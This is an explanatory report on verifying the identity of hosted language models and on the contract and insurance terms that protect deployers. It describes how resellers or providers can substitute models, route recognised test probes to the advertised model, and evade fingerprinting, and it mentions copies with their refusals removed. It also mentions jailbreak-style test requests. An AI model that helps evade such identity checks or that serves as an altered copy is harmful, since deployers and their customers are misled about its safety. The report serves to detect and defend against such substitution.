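A customer of a hosted service can't compute the model's digest, because the file stays on the provider's servers. The customer sends and receives text, sometimes with a few technical details such as the model's name. The provider fills in that name, so it doesn't prove which weights are running. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that customers typically see only a fixed interface and have no control over the provider's settings or logs.

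Comparing a hosted model's answers with those of a known copy is less conclusive than comparing their files. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran two open-weight models on their own machines and sent the same 100 queries to commercial services offering those models. The outputs never matched exactly, even with random word choice turned off, probably because different chips and software carry out the calculations slightly differently. A customer can therefore gather statistical evidence about which model a service is running, but needs the provider's cooperation for anything close to proof.

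### How a product name can point to a changing model

Many services accept a general product name, or alias, for whichever version the provider currently recommends. *Silent Updates* reports that DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over 19 months. Google's automatically updated Gemini alias always points to the latest stable model, and the hosting company Groq redirects requests for some older Llama models to newer ones. A customer that approved "deepseek-chat" in the first month would later have been using a different model without changing its own software.

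Pinning a snapshot avoids this if the provider honours the request, but the provider can still change the hidden instructions and filters around the model. These also differ between hosts. By default, Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI models that OpenAI's own service does not, so a bank that tests a model through one service and runs it through the other has not tested the system it uses.

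A silent update is a change the provider does not disclose that materially affects a system's behaviour. It may be an improvement and, unlike many cases of model substitution, it need not involve deceit.

### What developers and hosts disclose

In August 2026, Sophia Abraham and Ben Bucknall published *Silent Updates*, which scores nine AI developers on how well they disclose changes to the models they serve. The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, with scores ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. *Silent Updates* also scores seven companies that host other developers' models on a separate four-point scale, and six of them scored three. The table shows how many of the nine developers met each of a selection of the criteria.

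| What the developer provides | Developers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Version or date in its model names | 9 |
| Published safety figures | 7 |
| Documented way to request one fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Public list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 |
| Safety evaluation that names a fixed snapshot | 1, in part |
| Way for outsiders to confirm that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 |

Anthropic is the only developer that partly identifies the snapshot it evaluated. It states that it tested the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of its published figures are the highest results across several internal versions, including versions without safeguards, so they don't all describe the model that customers get. In its safety report on GPT-5, OpenAI uses product-line names, such as "gpt-5-main", and does not state which snapshot produced the results. Customers request dated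 snapshots, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07".

The host Replicate identifies each version of a model by a digest and keeps old versions available. A customer can record the digest of the version it assessed and request that version later. Of the 16 companies, Replicate came closest to offering the check that a deployer can make on a downloaded file, but the customer still relies on Replicate to run the requested version.

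One person scored all the companies, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently. The evidence came only from public documents and ordinary customer access, so a zero means the researchers found no public proof. A company may have better controls that it shows to large customers in private. The finding that no developer lets outsiders confirm which model it is serving is more reliable than the average scores, because it doesn't depend on how many points each question is worth and because the researchers searched for counterexamples before recording it.

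### Evidence from unofficial resellers

The most detailed evidence of model substitution concerns unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) identified 17 services that sold access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, including in countries where the developers do not offer them. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time the study was written.

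The researchers tested eight models at each of three resellers, for a total of 24 endpoints (the addresses where customers reach a model). Identity checks failed at 11 of the 24 (46%). In tests on services whose models the researchers knew, the same check wrongly flagged 3% of cases where the service was running the model it claimed to run. At that rate, false alarms would account for fewer than one of the 11 failures on average.

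Some failures are more suspicious than others. Four endpoints matched another developer's model, including two sold as GPT-5 that resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. The other seven matched a related model from the same developer, and some of those models were larger or newer than the one advertised. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 mini looked like the full GPT-5. A reseller would gain little from that swap, so a few of the failures may reflect careless routing or mistakes in the check.

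Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a medical exam through Google's own service, but about 37% through all three resellers. The identity check still identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash each time. The researchers suspect that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning turned off or cut short to save money, but they could not confirm this. For a health provider, such a drop would be as serious as a substitution, and an identity check alone would not detect it.

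These results do not carry over to official channels. The study's definition of a reseller excluded developers' own services, documented cloud channels such as Azure OpenAI, and routing platforms that disclose where they send requests. The three resellers tested were chosen partly for their popularity, and the researchers do not extend the results to the other 14. A bank would rarely buy from such a seller directly, but a small software supplier might do so to cut costs, and the bank would see no difference in the supplier's product. Price did not predict the loss of accuracy across the 24 endpoints, so paying more is not a reliable safeguard, although a sample this small could miss a modest effect.

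None of this shows that resellers were serving unsafe copies. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also sent harmful requests in forms designed to get past refusals, and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. In one test, a reseller's GPT-5 mini scored only slightly higher than the official service, at 0.04 against 0.02. Under the most effective attack, the resellers' Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower than Google's, at about 0.67 against 0.90. Removing the model's safety training should have raised its score.

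### Gateways and ordinary hosts

Commercial gateways, which offer many developers' models through one account, also show large differences. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise 24 models from features of their answers, such as the number of reasoning steps and the formatting. The program identified 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service as GPT-5. At the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the share identified as GPT-5 ranged from 13% to 97%.

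A share of 13% is hard to explain without some substitution, but a gateway's hidden instructions or settings can also change a model's answers, and the researchers did not establish the cause. As supporting evidence, they found that during one long conversation OpenAI's service reported a single system identifier for GPT-4o, while one gateway reported four. A customer can collect such details at no extra cost, but a provider could easily remove or invent them.

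Hosts of the same open-weight model often differ without any sign of deceit. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a third of the tested Llama services deviated from the published weights. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared hosts of one open-weight model and could tell apart 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute the differences to compression and the software that runs the model. A test sensitive enough to detect a small change in the weights may also detect these differences, so the customer needs to decide beforehand which ones matter.

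### Asking fixed questions

The simplest check is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues found that models usually name only their family and developer, and that they correctly answer questions about their size or compression less than 5% of the time. A provider can also give the model a hidden instruction to claim another identity. When the researchers told three other models that they were Llama, the models mostly identified themselves as Llama.

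Test questions with known answers give better evidence. The customer compares the service's score with the score it expects from the approved model, which would reveal a collapse like the one on the medical exam. Smaller changes are harder to detect, such as the difference between Llama 3 70B, which scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and a compressed version, which scored 77.8%.

The choice of test questions matters even when the substitute is much weaker. One reseller's GPT-4o mini appeared to be Qwen 2.5 7B, so Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested both models separately. GPT-4o mini scored 44.6% on difficult science questions and Qwen scored 42.9%, but the gap was wider on competition mathematics, where they scored 14.4% and 3.3%.

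A dishonest provider can recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the approved model. An organisation can avoid this by keeping its questions private, but to find an unsafe copy it must include requests that the approved model refuses, as it would when comparing two model files. The provider's filters may block those requests whether or not the model would refuse them, and its contract may restrict testing.

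### Comparing the statistics of many answers

Model equality testing compares a sample of the service's answers with a sample from a trusted copy of the claimed model, using the same prompts. The version that Cai and colleagues tried counts the positions at which two answers contain the same token:

difference = average matches within the trusted sample + average matches within the service's sample − 2 × average matches between the two samples

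Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service, but an answer from the trusted copy and one from the service match at only nine. The difference is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6, and it should be close to zero if both samples came from the same model. To judge whether 6 is large, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the difference each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the tester concludes that the service is behaving differently from the trusted copy.

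This test works poorly when a provider substitutes only some of the answers. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from a compressed version of it. When 20% came from the compressed version, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, no better than its false alarm rate.

It can also flag an honest provider that has only changed its settings. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also describes this problem. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B in nine legitimate configurations, with changes such as different hidden instructions or no reasoning, and applied six published tests. Each test wrongly flagged the real model in at least one configuration, and three did so every time the reasoning was off. Collecting more answers makes the false flags worse, because a larger sample shows more clearly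 that the settings differ.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that allows for honest changes in settings. The tester runs the claimed model on their own machine and measures how unlikely that model would be to give each of the service's answers. A change of settings tends to shift all these scores together, while occasionally substituting another model produces a few very unlikely answers. The test corrects for the overall shift and counts the very unlikely answers that remain.

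Mei and colleagues tried 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and type of request. When the substitute answered a tenth of 200 requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 combinations. It wrongly flagged 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. An older release of the same model was much harder to detect. In one combination, the test almost never detected it, even when it answered a quarter of the requests. In at least 79% of trials, the test also flagged a host that openly adds its own instructions. The test requires the model's weights, so it can't check a closed model. The researchers did not try it on a copy with its safety measures removed.

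### Fingerprinting a model

A fingerprint is a pattern in a model's answers that sets it apart from other models. The tester collects answers from many known models, trains a program to tell the models apart, and uses it to find which one the service most resembles. Zhang, Zhang and Qin fingerprint models by asking for random numbers and strings, because each model produces some more often than others. *AgentProv* (2026) uses a model's choices between equivalent tools when it acts as an agent.

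Fingerprinting is weak at detecting unsafe copies because the known model that a copy most resembles is usually its original. Lu and colleagues measured this with several kinds of substitute, including a version of Qwen3.5-27B with its refusals removed. Each score in the table is the chance that a test rates a substitute as more suspicious than an honest service, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column counts the trial settings in which the test raised acceptably few false alarms.

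| Test | Evidence used | Another developer's model | Compressed version | Retrained or edited version | Acceptable false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MET | Statistics of answers | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 1 of 18 |
| RUT | Rank of each answer among the claimed model's own | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 of 13 |
| LLMmap | Answers to specially written questions | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 11 of 18 |
| KBF | Typical mistakes at the edge of a model's knowledge | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 12 of 18 |
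| IRIS | Random numbers and strings | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 7 of 18 |
| AgentProv | Choice of tools | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0 of 18 |
| CertClaim | Several kinds combined | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 18 of 18 |

LLMmap, which produced the 45.83% figure for resellers, was fairly good at detecting another developer's model but no better than chance at detecting a retrained or edited version of the correct one. A reseller could therefore have passed that check while serving an unsafe copy of the correct model.

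In CertClaim, their own test, Lu and colleagues first run the genuine model in every configuration that the provider may legitimately use. They then give the service a batch of coding tasks and some separate probes, and raise an alarm only if no single configuration explains all the results. Using only behaviour in the coding tasks, the test detected the version without refusals 22.5% of the time with one batch and 100% of the time with four. With the probes added, one batch was enough to reach 100%.

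That is the most direct evidence that customers could detect an unsafe copy on a hosted service, but it comes from the test's designers and covers only coding services. The method also needs a trusted reference for comparison. For a closed model, this is the developer's own service, so the test could detect a substitution by a reseller but not by the developer.

A provider that recognises the probes can send them to the model it advertises. When Lu and colleagues simulated this for half of one set of probes, detection of two close relatives of Qwen3.5-27B fell to 15% and 10%. A simple program could pick out at least 99.6% of their artificial coding tasks, but only about 1% of tasks taken from real software projects. Customers should therefore base their probes on ordinary work. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite research in which a weaker model learned to imitate another model's fingerprint.

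### How many probes a customer needs

Suppose a supplier sends 5% of requests, chosen at random, to a substitute, and each probe that reaches the substitute recognises it half the time. The chance that any one probe exposes the substitution is 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%. The chance of at least one detection in n probes is:

1 − 0.975ⁿ

The chance of detection reaches 95% when n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.975 ≈ 118.3, so the customer needs 119 probes. The table gives the number of probes needed to reach 95% in other cases.

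| Share of requests sent to the substitute | Probe recognises it half the time | Probe recognises it one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 29 |
| 20% | 29 | 149 |
| 5% | 119 | 598 |
| 1% | 598 | 2,995 |

These figures assume that a probe never flags the real model. If it did so 1% of the time, 119 probes would give a 70% chance of at least one false alarm against an honest supplier. The customer could instead send 380 probes, about three times as many, and act only on eight or more flags. They would then wrongly accuse an honest supplier about 4% of the time and still have a 95% chance of catching the 5% substitution.

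The recognition rate is also uncertain. Zhang, Zhang and Qin tried their probes on 272 pairs of commercial models and set aside 54 pairs as too hard to tell apart, many of which were closely related models. An unsafe copy is closely related to its original, so general probes might recognise it far less than half the time.

Harmful requests should work better. If a provider of Gemma 2 9B sent 5% of requests to the edited copy that Messenger tested, which refused nothing, the share of harmful requests answered would rise from the original's 5% to 9.75%. The customer would need to send roughly 320 harmful requests to tell those two rates apart with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the substitution. It should get the provider's agreement first, because the provider could suspend its account for sending so many.

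A supplier that uses a substitute model only at busy hours would pass 119 probes sent on one quiet morning. Spreading the probes over several weeks and sending them through the same account as ordinary work makes the assumption of random selection more realistic.

### Token probabilities

A language model gives every possible next token a probability before it chooses one, and some services return these probabilities with the answer. A customer that has the weights of the model the service claims to run can run that model on the same text and compare the probabilities. If the customer's copy gives "approved" a 62% probability as the next word in a letter and the service reports 61%, a difference in hardware could explain the gap. A reported 40% would suggest different weights or settings.

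Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software-only test because the probabilities depend so closely on the model's weights. They also found that the probabilities vary between chips and software versions, even for the same model. Their experiment did not measure how often the test catches an altered model, so its ability to detect unsafe copies is plausible but unproven.

Many customers can't check a model by comparing its token probabilities with those of a reference copy. Of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025, four returned no probabilities and the rest returned them for at most 20 candidate tokens. The comparison also requires the model's weights, which nobody outside the developer has for a closed model. A dishonest provider could stop returning probabilities, or return genuine ones only when it suspects a test.

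### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation lets customers use digests to check a hosted model. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that the hardware isolates from the provider's other software and staff. The system computes digests of the weights and of the program that runs them, and the hardware signs them with a key built into the chip. The customer checks the signature and compares the digests with the ones it expects.

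This protection seems to slow a model only slightly. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one data-centre chip with and without it. With 64 requests at once, the protection cut total output from 971 to 943 tokens a second, about 3%, and raised the wait for the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds. A bank's customers would not notice that delay, although larger models spread over many chips might slow down more.

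The main obstacle is that the provider has to offer attestation. The customer also needs a trustworthy digest to compare with. The customer can compute one from an open-weight developer's release, but the developer of a closed model would have to publish the digest of the snapshot it evaluated. Without a trustworthy digest, attestation can show only that the model hasn't changed.

Attestation also has limits. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The encrypted connection has to end inside the protected environment, or the supplier could show a valid attestation from one machine and answer requests from another. A valid attestation, like a valid signature, does not show that the model is safe.

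### Applying the tests to the insurer's hosted systems

Two of the invented insurer's three systems are hosted. The supplier of its customer chatbot does not name the model, so the insurer cannot run an identity test, which needs a claimed model to compare the service with. The insurer can save the chatbot's answers to a private set of questions and repeat them every week. This may reveal a change, but it cannot show whether the model was safe at the start.

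The insurer should therefore ask the chatbot's supplier to name the exact model snapshot and every company between the supplier and the model's developer. If the supplier buys from the developer or through a documented cloud channel, the reseller results have little bearing on the chatbot. If the supplier can't or won't name its source, the insurer should treat the model's identity as unknown and limit what the chatbot can do.

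The coding assistant comes directly from the model's developer, so a secret substitution is less likely, but the insurer has no independent reference to test it against. The insurer can request a fixed snapshot and watch for changes. If a test on either system indicates a possible problem, the insurer should first ask the provider about recent updates, hidden instructions and reasoning settings, since legitimate changes to these can trigger most of the available tests.

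## Contract terms and insurance

A contract can require a supplier to name the model behind a hosted service, report changes to it, and pay some of the cost if the model turns out to be a copy with its safety measures removed. Suppliers seem more willing to share information than to accept liability, and most cap what they would pay. Insurance may not cover the rest, because standard exclusions for generative AI became available to insurers in 2026. A deployer should therefore use the contract mainly to learn about problems early, and plan to bear much of a large loss itself.

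### Published model terms and what suppliers accept

A private company can borrow terms from the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), which are optional and written for public bodies that buy high-risk systems. The procurement law scholar Sanchez-Graells complains in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the accompanying commentary gives little help in fitting the clauses into a full contract.

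The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for federal agencies, has a clause written specifically for language models. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause took effect on 19 October 2026, after the agency changed several duties in response to industry comments. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends copying the clause's structure but warns that a private buyer lacks the GSA's bargaining power.

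Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* uses a sample of AI contracts from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts, to compare the terms AI suppliers accept with those in online software contracts generally.

| Term | AI suppliers | Online software in general |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the supplier's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
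| Warrants that the service matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits the supplier to follow all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Mack does not state how many AI contracts the sample contained, so small differences may mean little, but the gap in warranties is large enough to take seriously. No published survey seems to count contract terms on model identity or stolen weights.

Standard terms give the customer very little protection. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined the terms of nine AI coding tools and found that they consistently make users responsible for checking the output. Anthropic's consumer terms limit its total liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the customer paid. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, 2026) found that all six generative AI services it studied disclaimed any assurance of quality or availability, even to paying customers.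 Both studies cover mainly published terms, and a bank with a large contract can often negotiate better ones.

ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a guide from a company that sells contract-review software, suggests that negotiation is most likely to succeed on disclosure, change management, audit rights and incident notification, which it lists among the clauses becoming standard. Accuracy warranties and liability for false answers are still contested.

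The model terms below are simplified, and a lawyer would need to adapt them.

### Naming the model and version

The buyer should first agree with the supplier exactly which model the contract covers, because most of the other terms depend on it. If the contract specifies only "an AI assistant", the supplier may be able to switch models without breaching it.

> The supplier will run only [model and snapshot] on [host], with the compression, hidden instructions and filters listed in the schedule.

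The technology blog tianpan.co (2026) recommends that contracts name the developer's identifier and version for the model, and that the supplier promise to keep that version available for a set period. It also describes changes that a contract may not cover. A supplier could replace a model of 70 billion weights with one of 34 billion under the same product name, compress the weights to save money, or adjust a filter and shift refusal rates by 20 percentage points. These examples are hypothetical, but they show why the contract term should cover settings as well as the model's name.

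The term is of little use if what it names can change. The European Commission's clauses define the AI system to include any new versions, so a buyer that fills in only the system's name has not tied the contract to a particular version. The clauses partly make up for this by requiring documentation of the version, how it relates to earlier ones, and how the supplier used or modified other companies' pre-trained models.

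### A warranty that safety measures are intact

A warranty is a contractual promise that a statement is true. If the statement is false, the customer can usually claim compensation without proving that the supplier was careless. Business Law Today (2024), which published a template AI addendum, recommends warranties because they give the customer a remedy when a system does not perform as promised.

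> The supplier warrants that the listed filters are working and that, on the agreed test, the share of harmful requests the model complies with is no more than [10] percentage points higher than for the developer's original release.

A promise that a model's safety measures are "intact" would be hard to enforce, because unaltered models differ so much in how often they comply with harmful requests. Comparing the model's compliance rate with that of its own original avoids this problem, if the contract allows a wide enough margin for chance differences. A margin of 10 percentage points suits a test with about 200 questions for each model.

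Suppliers often want to add "to the best of our knowledge", which protects a supplier that never checked. The buyer can instead ask the supplier to warrant facts it controls, either that it verified the digest or signature of an open-weight model or that it buys a closed model directly from the developer. Few AI suppliers warrant even that their service matches its documentation, so this narrower promise is probably easier to obtain. A buyer using the Commission's clauses could put the digest check in the annex on security measures, which already mentions tampering with pre-trained components.

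### Notice before changes

> The supplier will give [30] days' written notice before it changes the model or the listed settings, and will let the customer test the new version while the old one is still running. The supplier may make urgent security fixes sooner if it tells the customer the same day.

According to Zava, the GSA clause requires a contractor to make reasonable efforts to offer the new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. The overlap gives the customer time to repeat its assessment before it has to switch. An earlier draft of the clause, summarised by Alston & Bird, would have required 30 days' written notice before a contractor added or replaced a model.

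The GSA clause also covers changes that weaken a model's guardrails or make it less truthful. The contractor must report such a change within seven days and describe its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects found. Zava points out that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the customer may learn of it only after it has happened. If a supplier took 20 days to notice that an update had weakened refusals and another seven to report it, a bank would have used the weakened model for 27 days before being told.

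The supplier also decides which changes count as "material". The buyer can reduce disputes by listing changes that always require notice, such as new weights, different compression or a change of host.

### Notice of stolen weights or tampering

> The supplier will tell the customer within 72 hours of learning or reasonably suspecting that someone has stolen or altered the model's weights, including those of any version retrained for the customer, or has obtained a key used to sign them.

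Stolen weights can help an attacker find prompts that defeat the model's safety training. If the model was retrained on a bank's documents, the weights may also reveal some of what those documents contain. Early notice of the theft would let the bank restrict what the model can do while the supplier investigates.

The Commission's clauses do not require anyone to report stolen weights. The GSA clause gives contractors 72 hours to report a material violation of its terms, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A theft from the model's developer might not be a violation by the contractor, so the contractor might not have to report it.

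This term's main weakness is that the supplier can report only what it knows. A reseller may learn of a theft from the news, and the developer may not detect a theft at all.

### The right to test and audit

> The customer may use its ordinary account to test the service's identity, security and safety, including by sending requests that the model should refuse. The customer may also inspect the supplier's deployment records once a year and whenever it has reason to suspect a change. These rights override any conflicting terms of use.

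The GSA clause lets the government run its own automated tests on the system as its users receive it. Zava advises buyers to run such tests during a pilot, because a demonstration on a separate connection shows little about the service staff will use.

The Commission's clauses are more useful for audits. They let the buyer audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification, and the audit can include staff interviews and visits to the supplier's premises. The buyer pays the auditor and a reasonable fee for the supplier's costs, but owes the supplier nothing if the audit finds that the supplier failed to meet its obligations. An annual audit can still miss a substitution that lasts a month, and visiting a reseller's office reveals little about a model that runs on another company's servers.

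Standard terms may prohibit the tests a customer needs. *Silent Updates* found terms that restrict benchmarking, or could be read that way, at six of the nine developers it studied. Of the six, only Cohere mentions benchmarking explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services to develop competing products, which the paper argues could plausibly extend to benchmarking. The hosting company Together AI also prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

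Developers enforce their terms on competing products. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off access to its models for OpenAI, a direct competitor, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. A hospital that checks its own record summariser is much less able to copy the model, so these terms probably pose little risk to it. The hospital's test could still break rules against harmful requests or trigger an automatic suspension.

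The best way to negotiate an exception is to keep it narrow. The customer can promise to test only for its own assurance, never to train a model on the answers, and to publish the results only with permission. It can also name the account it will use, agree a maximum number of harmful requests and give the supplier's security team a contact. It should still keep its test questions private.

The contract should also say that the exception overrides any online terms an employee might later accept with a click. Wiley reports that the GSA clause overrides such terms. *Silent Updates* proposes legal protection for good-faith benchmarking in governance, auditing and academic research, but one suggested condition is non-commercial intent, which a bank's private test might not meet.

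### The same duties for subcontractors

> The supplier will name every company that hosts the model, routes requests to it or alters it, impose these duties on each, and remain responsible for what they do.

Without this term, a supplier could keep its promises even if its hosting company changed the model. The US Treasury's voluntary framework for financial firms also anticipates that contracts will include termination rights and require suppliers to disclose their own suppliers, according to ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026).

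The duty is hardest to pass on to a developer that publishes its weights for free, because the developer may not know the supplier exists. The contractors' association PSC (2026) called the GSA's draft obligations for these developers unworkable. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The final clause applies only to subcontractors that handle government data, and calls for the main contractor to use its best efforts to vet them.

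That limit is sensible for protecting data, but it leaves nobody responsible for the origin of an open-weight model. The buyer can make the supplier responsible for checking the model file it downloads. A large closed-model developer may also refuse terms passed down by a small software company. The buyer then needs to know which duties the developer rejected, so it can decide whether to accept the risk.

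### Indemnity and its cap

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a stated cause. In practice, it often covers claims by third parties.

> The supplier will cover the customer's losses, including investigation costs and claims by others, if the service runs a model other than the one named or a model with weakened safety measures. A separate cap of [amount] applies to these losses.

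Most indemnities do not cover harm caused by an altered model. The Commission's clauses cover only claims over intellectual property, data protection and similar rights. Even for intellectual property claims, only 33% of the AI suppliers in TermScout's sample indemnified their customers. Some suppliers also attach conditions. Treude notes that OpenAI's indemnity for business customers does not apply if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features, so a company could lose its protection if an employee switches off a filter.

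The cap on a supplier's liability often matters more than the wording of its indemnity. The law firm Honigman's *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts* explains that most agreements limit the supplier's total liability, including what it owes under an indemnity, to 12 months of fees. A customer that pays $100,000 a year could recover no more than that. An article in the National Law Review recommends a cap set at a multiple of the fees and an indemnity that covers the acts of subcontractors. If the supplier refuses to cover inaccurate or biased outputs, the customer can use the refusal to negotiate for human review.

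A higher liability cap helps only if the supplier can pay. Honigman advises customers to check that the supplier's insurance covers AI claims, because an insurance certificate may not list the policy's exclusions. Being named on the supplier's policy doesn't help if the policy excludes the loss. The customer also has to prove that the supplier ran the wrong model, which is one reason to negotiate access to deployment records.

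### Exit when a model is withdrawn

> If the developer withdraws the named model, or the supplier cannot show which model it is running, the customer may suspend use at once and end the contract without penalty. The supplier will return the customer's data and delete any weights retrained on that data.

A developer can withdraw a hosted model on short notice. Zava reports that on 30 September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would retire a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. A bank that takes three months to validate a new model would have had to stop using the system or switch to a replacement before fully validating it.

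A model's retirement date can depend on the host. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but *Silent Updates* found that Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. A customer could use such a gap to finish its tests if its contract allowed a change of host and the model's settings were the same on both hosts.

The GSA clause allows for the fact that a contractor can't keep another company's model running. The contractor must pass on the developer's notice within five business days and use its best efforts to provide access to the successor model. The government can suspend use of a model at any time. If it ends a contract because the contractor failed to comply, the contractor is liable for the cost of shutting the system down, up to 25% of the affected order.

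When a contract ends, the GSA clause requires contractors to delete government data and retrained weights, including backups, and to document the deletion. A forgotten copy could later leak. The law firm Venable (2026) also recommends securing transition help and the return of data in a usable format. None of these terms guarantees that a suitable replacement exists, so an organisation needs a way to continue the work without the model.

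### Why open-weight licences give little protection

A deployer that downloads an open-weight model usually gets no warranty. Apache 2.0, a common licence for such models, provides them "as is" and disclaims most liability. The developer receives no payment and does not know who will use the model or for what. Apache 2.0 lets a company that redistributes a model offer its own warranty for a fee, so a deployer that wants a warranty should buy from a company that offers one.

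Some developers include rules against harmful use in their model licences. Meta's Llama licence includes an acceptable use policy, and Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks the policy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that the Apache 2.0 licence leaves no legal room for such restrictions because it grants broad, unconditional rights.

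Someone who ignores a valid licence ban on misuse still has the model's weights, and the developer has to identify that person before it can sue. The makers of unsafe copies often use pseudonyms and may live in another country. A bank harmed by one of these copies usually can't enforce the licence, because the agreement is between the developer and the user.

People who reuse a model can also drop its licence restrictions. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of cases where a project used a model, the project dropped restrictive terms by adopting a more permissive licence. The original terms still apply, but the next user may never see them. A deployer should therefore read the licences of both the original model and the software that contains it.

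### Who may be liable for a modified model

When an unsafe copy causes harm, the person who altered it, the supplier that served it and the deployer that used it may all be liable. An injured customer will often pursue the deployer, because the customer already deals with it directly and an anonymous modifier is harder to find. Honigman notes that courts and regulators increasingly treat AI failures as the responsibility of the business that uses the system, though liability generally requires fault. An insurer that verified and tested its model would therefore have a better defence than one that installed a file from an unknown source without checking it.

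A claim against the original developer would be harder, because someone else removed the safety training. A claimant could argue that the developer should have foreseen the removal, but there seems to be no settled case law on this question.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive removes the need to prove fault for some types of harm. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product, including software supplied as an online service. The claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them. If the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered, the court must presume a defect unless the defendant rebuts the presumption. A manufacturer that can't show which model its product was running could therefore struggle to defend a claim.

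The directive matters much more to health providers than to banks. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. A patient injured by an altered model in a diagnostic device could have a claim. A bank customer who lost money because a chatbot helped a fraudster would have to rely on other law, since the directive does not cover purely financial loss.

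Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. A company that sold a diagnostic tool with an altered model could be liable even if it did not know about the alteration. A hospital that retrained the model inside a device might also take on this liability, depending on the change and how it used the device.

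The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This might protect a hobbyist who posts an unsafe copy for free, although it is unclear whether published weights alone count as open-source software. A company that builds the copy into a commercial product would not be exempt. It also could not use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person, so a $500,000 cap agreed between a supplier and a hospital would not reduce a patient's claim.

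### Insurance exclusions for generative AI

Older business insurance policies often covered AI losses without mentioning AI. For example, the law firm Fenwick says a cyber policy could cover a data breach involving an AI system. Insurers have started to define this cover more tightly, often by excluding AI.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them:

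- One removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation.
- Another removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- The third removes cover for bodily injury and property damage caused by a company's products or completed work.

The forms define generative AI broadly. According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition includes any machine-learning system trained on data that can create content such as text, images or code.

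Nobody seems to know how many policies contain the exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the exclusions, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Honigman reports that several major insurers have adopted them or similar wording. A deployer should check its own policies, especially at renewal.

The exclusions could also apply to an organisation that uses no AI. The Insurance Services Office's form *Exclusion – Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) excludes personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI and does not limit this to the policyholder's own use. If an outsider used an unsafe copy in an attack on a clinic and a patient sued the clinic for defamation, the insurer might try to rely on the exclusion. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that no leading case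 yet shows how courts will read these terms.

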